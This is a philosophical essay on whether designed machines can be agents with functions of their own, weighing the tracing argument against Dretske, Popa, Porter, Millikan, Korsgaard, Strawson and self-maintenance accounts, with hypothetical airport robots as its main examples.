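The tracing argument conflates two questions that Fred Dretske separated in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). One is what sets a process off, which he calls the *triggering cause*. The other is what made the system such that this trigger has this effect, which he calls the *structuring cause*. When the temperature in a room falls, a metal strip in the thermostat bends, closes a circuit and turns on the furnace. The falling temperature is the triggering cause. The electrician's wiring is a structuring cause, because it explains why a bent strip turns on the furnace and not, say, the garage light.

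Dretske thought of behaviour as a process in which something inside a system causes a movement or other outward change. Explaining why the system behaves as it does therefore means identifying a structuring cause, which explains why that inner state produces that change. He argued that reasons belong in this kind of explanation. A creature acts for a reason of its own when what its inner state *means* helps to explain why the state has come to control its movements. In "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), he used this idea to ask where agency begins.

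In a thermostat, the curve of a metal strip carries information about the temperature. This helps explain why the strip controls the furnace, but only because the electrician knew what the curve indicated and wired the strip to the furnace for her own reason, which was that she wanted a warm house.

Dretske's plant example is the scarlet gilia, a wildflower of the American West. It produces red flowers early in the summer, when hummingbirds pollinate it. Around the middle of July the hummingbirds leave, and the plant shifts to paler flowers, which attract hawkmoths. Some state inside the plant responds to the season and causes the change. Nobody designed this mechanism. Plants with it are common because their ancestors set more seed, but an individual plant changes colour because it inherited genes that make it do so. Nothing its inner state has indicated during its own life helped set up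 the mechanism.

Dretske's example is a bird that eats a monarch butterfly and vomits. Monarchs feed as caterpillars on milkweed, which can make them poisonous. The next day the bird sees a viceroy, a similar-looking butterfly, and leaves it alone. The sight of the viceroy triggers the avoidance, but the structuring cause is what happened the day before, when a perceptual state that registered those markings came just before a bad meal. That state now controls the bird's movements because of what it indicated *to this bird*. The bird is wrong about the viceroy, which may be edible, but its experience explains the mistake. It has a reason to fly off, though a poor one, and the reason is its own rather than one supplied by an electrician or an ancestor.

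The comparison supports part of the tracing argument. A warehouse robot fresh from the factory is like the thermostat, because the connection between detecting a box and lifting it exists for the engineers' reasons. But on Dretske's view, the thermostat fails his test mainly because it has no history of its own that explains its wiring, rather than because an electrician wired it. The gilia has no designer and still fails the test, while he allowed that an artifact might acquire meanings of its own by learning, though never at the moment of its creation.

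Dennett raised two objections to this view, the second taken from Jerry Fodor. First, learning keeps the connections that work and drops the others, and natural selection does much the same over many generations. If learning can give an inner state a meaning that explains behaviour, it is not obvious why natural selection cannot. Dretske can answer that learning rewires the individual whose behaviour we are explaining, whereas selection only determines which individuals there are. Second, Fodor objected that the theory needs a boundary between the period in which a state is acquiring its meaning and the period in which it can be mistaken, and nothing marks that boundary. This seems less damaging, since many distinctions have vague boundaries and the bird's second day clearly falls in the later period.

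The more important limit is that Dretske's condition requires more than self-movement. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. The chick moves itself, but by Dretske's test it does not do so for a reason of its own. A machine could likewise fail his test and still be the causal source of its movements in McAdam's sense.

### Goals that belong to someone else

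Some philosophers accept that a machine can act but hold that its goals come from people. Popa takes this position in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. She uses an undemanding notion of *minimal agency*, which requires an agent to be distinguishable from its surroundings, to do something in them by itself, and to do it according to some goal or norm. Advanced AI systems can meet all three conditions, but she argues that the goal belongs to the people who research, design and approve the system. A system may set its own goals along the way, but these are sub-goals that help it achieve what the designers wanted.

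Her example is a program that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are unclear. Popa says nobody could explain this behaviour from the program's calculations alone, but it makes sense once we know that the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. We can still understand a learning system's goals when we can't follow its workings. For the same reason, she thinks there is still responsibility when a system does something its makers could not predict. If a Mars rover taught itself new ways of exploring and drove into a hole, it would have failed at exploring, and the team that set this goal would have to do better next time.

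Popa contrasts this with animals, whose goals are survival and reproduction whether or not the animals can represent those goals. She extends the contrast to artificial life. Even if scientists created organisms that reproduced, she argues, the research project would explain the reproduction, because the scientists might have found it cheaper than making each generation from scratch. That explains why the first organisms could reproduce, but it becomes less convincing after a thousand generations in an abandoned laboratory. The organisms would then reproduce whether or not anyone had a project, and a biologist could explain their reproduction without knowing about the original one.

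Popa accepts premises 1 and 2 of the tracing argument but rejects the conclusion that the behaviour has its source in the designer *and not in the agent*. Her program does something by itself, though for other people's ends. On her view, design determines whom the behaviour serves and who must answer for it.

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Zoë Porter (2021) reaches a similar division by considering responsibility. Porter describes a care home where robots help residents stand and adapt to each person. When a resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, the robot wrenches his shoulders. Nobody foresaw this or could have stopped it in time. Porter argues that the harm is still attributable to people because they delegated the task. They include those who put the robot to work in the home and those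 higher up who designed, constrained and approved it for that purpose. In Porter's view, the harm can be traced to them even if they had no control or knowledge at the moment it occurred.

Porter does not think this must always be so. Her fifth chapter asks whether a machine could be a moral agent, and considers arguments about the source of moral actions and about function. She thinks today's systems are not moral agents, but that adaptive systems embedded in a wider moral system might one day learn or evolve to act genuinely for the good of others. She argues that this would be enough for them to bear a small share of responsibility, as a human delegate sometimes shares it with the person who sent him.

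Porter's talk of learning and evolving suggests why the care robot doesn't already qualify, even though its whole function is to help others, but this reading goes beyond what she claims. If the makers installed the function of helping Tom, it expresses their regard for him. The regard could be the robot's own if its dealings with people had led it to put their good first. This would bring Porter close to Dretske, with moral concern in place of the bird's aversion to butterflies. Either way, she treats the fact that only humans are responsible as a fact about present machines, not as a consequence of their having been made, which is hard to reconcile with premise 4.

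### What tracing can establish

These writers make at least four different claims about the designer: that she is a *cause* of the behaviour, that she *explains the design*, that she *intended* the act, and that she is *answerable* for it. The tracing argument is persuasive partly because all four are often true together.

Behaviour comes from a designer in the weakest sense when the designer is one of its causes. The engineers are among the causes of the robot's lifting the box, but so are the miners who dug the ore for its frame. Mary's grandparents are among the causes of her opening the window. Causes come in long chains, and an earlier cause does not stop a later one from being a cause too.

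Explaining the design is more specific because it identifies the people who made the robot respond to boxes as it does. But suppose a surgeon repairs a nerve so that a patient's hand closes again when she tries to close it. The surgeon is a structuring cause of every grip that follows and can explain better than anyone why the hand works. When the patient picks up a cup, though, the action is still hers. The surgeon supplied only the means, to a patient who already had purposes of her own, whereas the robot's engineers supplied both the means and the purposes. The example therefore shows that an agent can be the source of its actions even if someone else determined how its function is implemented, but it leaves open whether that holds when someone else determined the function itself.

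Intending an act is also not enough to make the planner its source. A host who wants her olives eaten may put them in front of a guest she knows cannot resist them, but her plan succeeds only if the guest eats them. The case for treating the planner as the source is stronger when the planner also created the agent to perform that very act, as in Alfred Mele's case of a deliberately designed zygote and the related argument by Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä about robots. Even then, the planner's success consists in the agent doing something, and a defender of premise 4 has to explain why it was not really the agent that did it.

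Answerability is the easiest to separate from the rest. If a dog bites a visitor, a court may hold the owner liable because *the dog* bit him. The law would not need a rule about owners and their animals if animals never did anything. Much of Ted's case and most of Popa's and Porter's arguments concern answerability, and on that subject they are convincing. If a company could escape blame by pointing out that its robot acted by itself, it could avoid responsibility too easily. But we can hold the company to account without denying that the robot acted.

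Wolf's operator does displace the android, and he does something that none of these four relations involves. He takes in what the android sees and works out each response himself, so the control that would have made the movements the android's own happens in him. A designer who has finished her work does not do this, however thorough she was. If premise 4 is true of her, it must be for a different reason, and the best candidate is the robot's purpose. One could hold that an agent acts on its own account only if the ends it serves are its own, and that a *derived function*, which a thing has because of the intentions or functions of what made it, can never be its own.

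### Whether natural selection makes our purposes borrowed too

Dennett thought that anyone who attributes a designed agent's behaviour to its designer will have trouble making an exception for human beings. He imagined that you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule for some four hundred years. You could install the capsule in a well-chosen spot, but then it could not move if someone decided to build a motorway there. So you put it inside a giant robot that can look for energy and avoid danger. You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. It may have to bargain with other people's robots for fuel, form alliances, and pursue its own projects for a century at a time. Another robot might even persuade it to give up the mission.

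If a designed agent's purposes are borrowed from its designer, then all of this robot's purposes are borrowed from you, the sleeper. Richard Dawkins had described living things in much the same way, as survival machines that natural selection has built to carry genes into the future. We have desires and plans because creatures capable of them passed on their genes, and our interests can diverge from those of our genes, just as the robot's projects can diverge from yours. By the same reasoning, our purposes are borrowed too. If borrowed purposes are good enough for agency, the robot may have it; if they are not, we lack it as well. Samuel had partly recognised this. He wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and human action as mechanical as the machine's. Dennett accepts the comparison with machines but denies that it makes the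 will an illusion.

The natural objection is that a purpose can be derived only from something that has it. You wanted to reach the twenty-fifth century, and the engineers wanted clear aisles, but genes do not want anything and evolution has no plan. Dennett admits this difference, and also calls genes as stupid as anything could be. He answers that selection still favours a trait for one effect and not another, as it favoured hearts for pumping, and that this is enough to give the trait a function. He thinks the purposes of designers, users and selectors count equally in giving something a function. An American vending machine built to accept quarters can be shipped to Panama, where a coin of the same size and weight is legal tender. If the new owner chose it because it accepts that coin, detecting the coin is now its function, though nothing inside it has changed.

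The reply is right that natural selection is not a person. According to the tracing argument, a designed agent's behaviour has its source in *somebody else*, and nobody could have the relationship to Mary that the engineers have to the robot. So the parity objection does not show that the tracing argument, as stated in premise 4, would make natural selection the source of our actions.

But the reply shows only that no one else has a claim to our purposes, which is not enough to make them ours. Mary did not choose the function that evolution gave her any more than the robot chose to clear aisles. If an unchosen function is good enough for her, then the robot's fault cannot be that its function is unchosen, or that something outside it fixed both the function and the implementation. The only remaining fault is that the outside thing had a mind, and it is difficult to see why that should matter.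 Imagine two collies with the same anatomy and temperament, one from a line that shepherds bred deliberately and the other from a line that evolved the same habits on an island of wild sheep. It would be strange if only the second moved itself. Similarly, many people have believed that a creator designed the animals, but few of them concluded that cheetahs do not really chase gazelles.

Someone who still feels a difference between the cheetah and the warehouse robot may be responding to who benefits from each one's function, rather than to whether it had a designer. The cheetah's function benefits the cheetah, while the robot's benefits its owners. A benevolent creator could make an animal for the animal's own sake, but the engineers did not build the robot for the robot's sake. This is close to Popa's contrast between human goals and survival. It fits the robot well but animals only roughly,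 because selection favours reproduction even when it harms the animal. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies within weeks. If the salmon's function must serve its own good to count as its own, we need an account of that good that does more than point out that salmon have no engineer.

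## The case that an agent can have the function of deciding its own function

The tracing argument starts from the premise that the designer chose the agent's overall function. A designer could try to make that premise false by leaving the choice to the agent. Suppose the firm that made McAdam's baggage robot builds a new model with the same wheels, arms and sensors but no set job. The engineers deliver it to the terminal and instruct it only to find useful work. After a few days the robot starts taking passengers in wheelchairs to their gates. Nobody at the firm chose this work, and some of the engineers may not have known that airports needed it.

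The new robot has a *second-order function*, which is to decide what its more specific function will be. According to the proposal, the engineers are the source of this function but not of any more specific one. When the robot pushes a wheelchair, it serves a function it gave itself, so the pushing is its own in a way that carrying baggage was not.

Suppose parents tell their daughter to make something of her life, and she becomes a vet. They gave her a general task, but they did not choose veterinary medicine, and nobody would say that they treat sick dogs through her. The comparison is imperfect because her parents did not build the mind she used to choose.

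A defender of the tracing argument will reply that the new robot's overall function is to find itself work, and that the engineers chose that function. Samuel would have called pushing wheelchairs a subsidiary intention, and Popa would call it a sub-goal of the engineers' goal.

Whether "sub-goal" is the right word depends on what the engineers wanted. If they wanted the terminal to run smoothly, and thought a robot on the spot would see what needed doing better than they could, then pushing wheelchairs is a means to their end and Popa's description is right. If they wanted only that the robot should have an occupation of its own choosing, then pushing wheelchairs is one of many things that would count as getting what they wanted, not a means to it. David Wiggins, writing about Aristotle in the 1970s, distinguished finding the means to an end from working out what would amount to achieving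 it. Deciding what a good holiday would be leaves far more to the traveller than finding the cheapest flight to a beach she has already picked. Firms that build machines usually want something from them, so Popa's description probably fits most real cases. The proposal is most likely to work where the designers have no further use for the outcome.

### Berkich's own answer

Berkich answers the sceptics' puzzle about design specifications differently. He accepts that the designers choose the machine's goal, but argues that the machine could still form intentions in pursuing it. He sets weaker requirements for having an intention than Baker did in 1981, and he takes a wider view of what programming can be.

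Baker had adopted Hector-Neri Castañeda's account, on which intending to do something means thinking, with endorsement, "I shall do it". Berkich prefers an account drawn from Davidson. A person does one thing with the intention of achieving another if she favours the second, believes the first will bring it about, and acts because of these attitudes in the right way. Baker could object that the belief has to be about the person herself, so intending would still require self-consciousness. Berkich answers that a creature can believe something *of* itself without thinking of itself as "I". He imagines Thog, a caveman who scrambles up a tree to escape a sabre-toothed tiger. If Thog first had to think "I shall climb this tree", he would lose time and probably be killed. Similarly, a robot would need to represent itself, as it might represent its own position on a map, but it would not need to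 be self-conscious.

Baker supposed that a machine has only the information that its programmer supplies. Berkich replies that some machines learn by trial and error, some programs evolve through mutation and selection, and some programs are written by other programs. In the last two cases, he says, there is in a sense no programmer. He also quotes Turing on learning machines, which seemed paradoxical to some people because a machine's rules should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, leaving nothing for learning to change. Turing answered that the rules that change are less pretentious ones, with only "an ephemeral validity", and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

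The parallel suits a second-order function well, because a constitution lays down how people are to make laws but leaves most of the laws to them. The drafters of the US Constitution did not write last year's tax code just because they set the rules for passing it. But Berkich does not draw this conclusion. His Mars rovers decided only their routes, which he calls intention-formation of the crudest sort. If he is right, a robot can have its own intentions about *how* to do its job, but the proposal requires a robot that also decides what its job is.

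### Sartre's paper-knife and Korsgaard's agent

Jean-Paul Sartre gave the best-known statement of the idea that a being might settle its own purpose. In a 1945 lecture, published as *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, he described a paper-knife, a blade for cutting the pages of books. The craftsman knew what the knife was for before he made it, so its essence, Sartre's term for what it is and what it is for, came before its existence. Sartre said that people who believe in a creator think of human beings in the same way, with God as the craftsman. As an atheist, he concluded that nobody had a purpose in mind for human beings, and that a person first exists and then makes herself into something definite through her choices.

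The engineers in the example are trying to build a paper-knife that resembles a person in this respect. Sartre would probably say that they have failed, because they knew their robot was for finding work. On his view, human beings do not even have the function of choosing their function, because nobody assigned them that task. A requirement that an agent have no prior function would exclude every designed agent by definition. It would also exclude us if natural selection gives things functions.

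Sartre also thought that being conscious of a role always includes being able to abandon it, a requirement that does not depend on atheism. In *Being and Nothingness* he described a café waiter whose movements are a little too quick and precise, as though he were trying to be a waiter in the way that an inkwell is an inkwell. He cannot be a waiter in that way, because any morning he could stay in bed and lose his job. A robot that settled on wheelchairs and could never again consider anything else would not meet this requirement, even if it had picked wheelchairs itself.

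Christine Korsgaard holds in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that actions have a function, which is to constitute the agent who performs them, so she does not ask an agent to begin without a function. A house with a leaking roof is bad *as a house*, and an action is likewise bad as an action if it fails to make the person the unified author of what she does. Suppose a woman wants to finish some promised work and also wants to go to the beach. If the stronger urge simply moves her, then on Korsgaard's view something in her has produced the movement, but she has not. If she decides that promised work comes first, she chooses as a whole person and makes herself the agent whose principle that is. Berdini, in a doctoral thesis on Korsgaard, calls this an authorship view of agency because it specifies how an agent's psychology must be organised for an action to be her own.

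If an agent constitutes itself, it seems that someone must do the constituting before the agent exists. Korsgaard calls this the paradox of self-constitution. She answers that there is no such earlier stage, because living things are always making themselves into what they are, and a person does this by acting.

Korsgaard's account also requires the agent to value what she chooses. Fyfe (2023) sets out the reasoning in *Constructing Our Moral World*. Agents must regard the ends they freely choose as good. On Korsgaard's view they cannot find this goodness in the ends themselves, so they must regard their own choosing as what makes the ends worth pursuing. Fyfe notes that someone who stopped here would hold a position much like Sartre's. Korsgaard goes on to a Kantian morality by arguing that anyone who grants her own choices this power must grant it to everyone else's. Fyfe thinks this is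 the most doubtful step, but the proposal about robots does not depend on it.

On this account, the wheelchair robot has at most part of what it needs. It may have a controller that keeps its cleaning routine from interfering with its pushing routine, which would give it a minimal kind of unity. But nothing in the example so far suggests that it regards pushing wheelchairs as worth doing. McAdam would object, as he did to Velleman and Bratman, that valuing is too much to ask of an agent. Korsgaard can partly avoid the objection, because she thinks other animals act too, with their instincts as their principles. She thinks only people can ask whether an impulse gives them a reason to act. A being without that ability could still move itself, but it is hard to see how it could decide its own function.

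### How a new function can come from an old one

Sartre and Korsgaard describe choosing a purpose, but a function in the sense used so far is something a thing can fail to perform. On the selected-effect account, a thing's functions come from what its ancestors did, and no earlier robot pushed wheelchairs. In her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, Millikan explained how new functions can arise.

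Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, uses the example of a chameleon, whose colour she takes to be camouflage. On her account, the mechanism that rearranges the pigments in its skin has a *relational* function, which is to make the skin match whatever the animal is sitting on, rather than to produce a particular colour. When the chameleon climbs on to a brown branch, the mechanism acquires the *adapted* function of turning the skin brown, for as long as the animal stays there. The brown colour then has a *derived* function, which is to keep predators from seeing the chameleon on this branch. If the animal climbed on to a plastic chair of a shade no chameleon had ever met, the mechanism would have the function of producing that shade, although none of its ancestors had ever done so.

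Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, gives an exact definition of derived proper functions. Suppose a mechanism has two functions and performs one of them by first performing the other. If it makes something while performing the earlier function, and makes it in roughly the normal way, then the product has the later function as its derived function. For instance, a honey bee's dancing mechanism has the function of producing a dance whose angle corresponds to the direction of nectar, and thereby of sending other bees to it. Even if a particular dance points south-east, where no bee of that line has found nectar before, it still has the derived function of sending the other bees south-east, and it fails if they go north.

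Some functions produced in this way are much newer than a compass bearing. Millikan's example is sea otter pups, which learn what to eat from their mothers. A pup whose mother eats sea urchins acquires a state with the derived function of making it gather sea urchins, while a pup whose mother eats abalone acquires a taste for abalone. Roloff suggests that people have a mechanism with the function of forming a concept of whatever they have just come across. Someone who hears about democracy for the first time would then acquire a concept with the function of collecting information about democracies, although democracy played no part in human evolution. The philosopher Justin Garson had objected that derived functions cannot be this new, since a bee can vary its dance only slightly and will never dance about communism. Roloff replies that this limit is specific to the bee's dance, because how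 new a derived function can be depends on how general the original relational function was.

The robot's second-order function is relational and extremely general. Roughly, it is to do work that is needed wherever the robot is and that nobody is doing. This terminal has too few people to push wheelchairs, so the robot acquires the adapted function of pushing wheelchairs. The setting in its memory that records the choice has the derived function of getting passengers to their gates. If the robot delivers someone to the wrong gate, it malfunctions, even though nobody told it to take people to gates.

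McAdam's account of parts and wholes applies to the robot with one adjustment. The gripper's function is to do whatever the robot's work requires, which at this airport is holding wheelchair handles. But pushing wheelchairs cannot be what makes the robot the kind of thing it is, because then it would become a different machine every time it changed jobs. Its nature has to depend on its second-order function, the one the engineers chose.

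Millikan's view of adapted and derived functions also helps the defender of tracing. She warns that these functions only look new, and calls them "fragments torn from the same old relational functions operating in new contexts". She thinks we should describe a function in the most general terms that explain how a thing performs it. An adding machine may show 237 one day and 257,000 the next, but it does the same thing on both days, giving the sum of the numbers someone entered. Similarly, a robot that pushes wheelchairs here and would have shovelled snow elsewhere is doing one thing, finding needed work, which is what its engineers built it to do.

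However, the theory does not make the job the engineers' own. Under Millikan's 1989 definition, a thing has a derived function if an earlier device had that function in the circumstances and normally performs it by producing things of that kind. The robot's second-order function comes from the engineers' intentions in this way, and its job comes from its second-order function. But Millikan also counts explicit human purposes as derived functions, because people form them using general capacities for learning and reasoning that natural selection gave them. If a derived function could never be an agent's own, treating sick dogs would not be the vet's own purpose either.

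The theory also does not make the job the robot's own. A chameleon's colouring mechanism acquires a new adapted function whenever the animal changes branches, but the chameleon does not decide what that function is. Millikan explains how an agent can come to have a specific function that nobody assigned to it, but not how the agent *settles* that function, which is also part of the proposal.

A rival theory would make the robot's function less dependent on the engineers. Garson and David Papineau dislike using derived functions to explain what arises within a single lifetime. They propose that a process inside an individual can create functions directly when it keeps some items and drops their competitors because of what each does. Suppose the robot tried a dozen routines and kept the one for wheelchairs because it worked. On their theory, the routine would get its function from that history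 inside the robot, not from anybody's intentions. Roloff thinks Millikan's theory already allows the products of such processes to have functions, and biologists may not mind which theory they use. The choice matters more here because the dispute is about where the robot's function comes from. But even on the rival theory, the engineers built the process that determines which routines the robot keeps.

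### Three ways of finding a job

Whether the robot decides anything depends on how it arrives at its job. Imagine three versions, all of which end up pushing wheelchairs.

In one version, the engineers rank forty jobs, from moving baggage down to polishing handrails, and program the robot to take the highest-ranked job that nobody is doing. The robot finds out which jobs are vacant, which is a real contribution because nobody at the firm knows. By McAdam's standard, the robot itself looks round the terminal and takes up the work. But it has no part in determining what makes a job worth taking, so its choice of job is its own only to the extent that the Mars rovers' choice of route was theirs.

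The robot would have contributed even less if the engineers had listed every airport with a job beside it. Millikan remarks that if an adding machine looked up each sum in a huge chart, no general principle would explain how it got them right. A robot with a chart of airports would likewise be looking up an assignment rather than finding work.

Another version of the robot picks one of the forty jobs at random, using the decay of a radioactive sample, and gets pushing wheelchairs. The engineers settled what was on the list and gave every job an equal chance, but neither they nor the robot settled that it would push wheelchairs. So an agent does not always decide what its designer leaves open. On Millikan's theory, the robot has an adapted function, adapted to the number it drew, so an agent can have a new and specific function that nobody chose.

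People also fall into occupations by accident. Someone might take the first job she sees in a newspaper and, twenty years later, be unable to imagine doing anything else. If the work has become hers, this is because she later found reasons to stay when she could have left, whereas the robot that drew lots just keeps its number.

The last version revises its criterion through experience. The engineers tell it to begin by choosing whichever job saves the staff the most minutes, and to record signs that its work is going well, such as staff sending for it again and passengers not complaining. For the first month it carries paperwork between offices, because that saves the most minutes. Its records then show that nobody minds when paperwork arrives late, but passengers left waiting for wheelchairs miss their flights. The robot comes to give less weight to minutes saved and more to the harm a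 delay would do, so it puts wheelchairs first. An identical robot at a snowbound airport develops a different criterion and clears the paths.

In this version, the engineers chose the starting criterion, the signs of success, and how much each result should change the weights. The robot's interactions with the terminal then determined its current criterion, which determined its job. Of the three versions, this one has the best claim to have chosen its job. The engineers never had its current criterion in mind and might even reject it, and a full explanation of why the robot pushes wheelchairs has to include what it learned. The robot also meets part of Sartre's requirement, because it can leave the job if its reasons for taking it no longer hold.

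This version is a serious challenge to the tracing argument, whose fourth premise applies only if somebody outside the agent chose whatever in the agent settles what it does. A criterion that nobody outside the robot chose now settles what work it does. A defender can answer that the engineers chose the criterion by choosing the procedure that produced it. But choosing something does not generally amount to choosing its results. Someone who plants an acorn, for example, does not choose the shape of the oak. The defender could instead say only that the engineers' choices, together with the terminal, led to the criterion. That is true, but other people's choices, together with the vet's circumstances, also led to many of her purposes.

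Korsgaard would still object that the robot treats being sent for again as a sign of success only because the engineers told it to, and that it has no view about whether being sent for is worth anything. Suppose the robot could also question any of its standards, though only by relying on the others. It might notice that one supervisor sends for it whenever he wants to avoid his own work, and that those days go badly by every other sign, and so stop counting his requests.

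### Where the first standard comes from

An agent that decides its own function needs a standard to decide by, and it either received that standard from elsewhere or decided on it. If it received the standard, whoever supplied it seems to have settled what the agent's function would be. If it decided on the standard, it must have used a further one, and the same question arises about that one.

Galen Strawson turned this regress into what he calls the Basic Argument, in "The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility" (1994). In outline it runs as follows:

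1. When a person acts for reasons, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including her desires, values and principles.
2. To be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must therefore be ultimately responsible for being that way, at least in the respects that matter.
3. She can be responsible for being that way only if she chose to be so, in the light of some principles of choice.
4. She must then be responsible for having those principles too, which requires an earlier choice in the light of earlier principles, and so on without end.
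5. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for what she does.

The argument does not assume determinism. If one of the person's early principles arose by chance, she is no more responsible for it than the robot was for the job it drew by lot.

Sartre would stop the regress with a choice that rests on no standard. In the lecture about the paper-knife, he describes a student in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother, who lived only for him, and leaving to fight with the Free French. Sartre told him that no rule could decide the matter and that he was free to choose. Asking for advice would not help either, because the student would pick an adviser knowing roughly what he would hear. Charles Taylor objected in the 1970s that the student faces a dilemma only because his mother and his country already have a claim on him.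 If his choice created those claims, he could end the dilemma by declaring one of them void. A choice based on no standard would also be hard to tell apart from drawing lots, so it is a poor candidate for what makes a function the agent's own.

A more promising reply accepts that everyone's first standards come from somewhere else. On this view, an agent must be able to revise its standards to own them, but it need not have created the first ones. The vet learned from her parents to want approval and to care about animals. In her thirties she notices that wanting approval has led her to prolong the lives of suffering pets because their owners begged her to. She judges this by her concern for the animals and starts to give approval less weight. One day she may question that concern too. Turing's example of the American constitution is similar, because people could use its amendment procedure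 to amend the procedure itself.

Strawson anticipated this reply, pointing out that how a person tries to change herself, and how far she succeeds, depend on how she already was. This is true, but Strawson was attacking a kind of responsibility so deep that it could justify rewarding people in heaven or punishing them in hell. One can agree that nobody has that and still distinguish the vet from a woman whom a hypnotist has made into a vet. The first vet came to her present purposes through her own assessments and the hypnotized woman did not, though neither created her first standards. Whether a function is an agent's own seems to depend on a difference of this kind, which the Basic Argument does not rule out.

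The regress also gives no more reason to doubt robots than to doubt humans. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* quotes Wolf's denial that her android is "in ultimate control" of its values, personality or actions. If ultimate control means having chosen one's first standards, then by Strawson's reasoning Wolf was not in ultimate control of her own values, personality or actions either. A defender of tracing who relies on the regress must either give up human ownership as well or explain why a designer's contribution matters more than a parent's or a gene's.

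The parity between robots and people helps only robots that can revise their standards roughly as people can, and it is hard to say how much they must be able to revise. Requiring that an agent be able to revise all its standards would be too strict. Velleman thinks no agent could step back from the desire to act in accordance with reasons, and few people could talk themselves out of minding pain. But a robot that could only swap two jobs on its list would hardly own the list. Ownership on this view probably comes in degrees, and the robot that learned to discount the supervisor's requests would own its standards more fully than one that could only adjust its weights.

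A second-order function is still a function, so the robot can fail at it. Suppose the most flexible of these robots concluded, by its own revised standards, that no work in the terminal was worth doing, and parked itself by a window. The engineers would call it broken, and on the maker's-intention account they would be right. If the vet gave up work at fifty to sit in her garden, she might disappoint her parents, but their wishes would not make her choice a malfunction. The engineers could remove this difference by letting the robot revise even the instruction to find work. It would then have no task left to fail at, and it is unclear what would make one occupation better *for the robot* than another, or than standing by the window.

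## The case that only self-maintaining beings have functions of their own

The robot that parks itself by the window loses nothing by standing there, but a bacterium that stopped looking for food would starve. Some philosophers and biologists think this difference matters because an agent's own functions are the ones that help keep it in existence. Nobody has to assign such a function, and the agent does not have to choose it, so the agent needs no earlier standard to choose by. If this view is right, most machines have only the functions that people give them, however freely the machines pick their jobs.

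### How a bacterium keeps itself going

A bacterium such as *E. coli* has a membrane that keeps its molecules close enough together to react. The reactions release energy and produce the materials from which the cell repairs its membrane. Without these repairs, the membrane would decay, the molecules would drift apart, and the reactions would stop. The cell also has to keep taking in food to sustain the reactions.

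The bacterium reaches food by rotating its flagella, long filaments that work like propellers. It swims in straight runs with random tumbles between them, and it tumbles less often while the sugar concentration around it is rising. It therefore drifts towards the sugar, although it detects only whether the concentration is rising or falling, not where the sugar is. The sugar then fuels the reactions that build the flagella.

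Theorists call this kind of arrangement *closure of constraints*. A constraint is a structure that channels a process and remains intact, as a pipe channels water. The membrane and the flagella are constraints on the flow of matter and energy through the cell. They belong to a closed set because each depends on others in the set for its production or repair.

In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno Bergareche (2009) used this idea to make the self-maintenance account of function more exact. They require the system that a part helps to maintain to be closed in this sense, as the bacterium is. The loop explains why the flagella are still there, which the selected-effect account also tries to explain. But like Cummins's account, theirs refers only to how the cell works now. If a perfect duplicate of a bacterium formed by chance, its parts would have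 functions as soon as the loop was running.

A candle flame also helps maintain itself, by melting the wax that feeds it and drawing in fresh air. Mossio and his co-authors exclude such cases by requiring the system to be *differentiated*, meaning that it makes distinct parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways, whereas a flame does not make its own wick.

### Three conditions for being an agent

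Even with a theory of what parts are for, we still need to know which wholes can act. *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, proposes three conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. They resemble the three parts of Popa's minimal agency, but Popa allows other people to supply an agent's goal, while *Defining Agency* requires the norm to come from the system itself.

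Their *individuality* condition requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on. A bacterium avoids this regress because its own processes build its boundary.

Their *interactional asymmetry* condition requires the system to be the active source of what passes between it and its surroundings. It is harder to say what this means than it looks. Supplying the energy cannot be necessary, because a gliding bird acts even though the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence do not help much either, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way. Barandiaran and his co-authors therefore describe the asymmetry with three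 equations, in which S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since the change in each depends on both. The last equation breaks the symmetry because, over some period T, the agent's state changes some of the conditions themselves. The diver's muscles take her from standing on solid ground to free fall, after which gravity moves her, whereas the person who slipped made no such change.

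Their *normativity* condition requires the system to regulate this activity by a norm of its own. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, but the person does not regulate them by any norm, so they are not actions. The system must also be active. When a mother warms her kitten, the kitten's warmth meets a norm of its own body, but the mother produces that warmth, so getting warm is not the kitten's action.

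Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to a bacterium, which meets all three when its swimming depends on the state of its metabolism. The conditions also give fairly clear results for thermostats and baggage robots, though Barandiaran and colleagues do not discuss either.

A thermostat fails the individuality condition, because whether the wiring or the furnace counts as part of it depends on what the electrician finds convenient. It has some claim to be active, since it changes how the room gains heat by switching the furnace on. But it does so through a single strip of metal that responds to temperature in a fixed way, and on this account an agent acts as a whole, not through an isolated mechanism. The thermostat clearly fails the normativity condition, because the householder sets the temperature and nothing happens to the thermostat if the room freezes.

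The baggage robot does better on activity, because it changes course when a fuel truck gets in the way. Its individuality is doubtful, because although bolts hold it together, its gripper would last just as well on a shelf, and the robot's work does nothing to rebuild the gripper. Dropping a suitcase is a failure by the airport's standards, but it doesn't affect whether the robot continues to exist. Teaching the robot to return to its charger would make its behaviour a little more like the bacterium's, but a robot with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for a year and work again once recharged, whereas a swimming bacterium that runs out of energy soon starts to fall apart.

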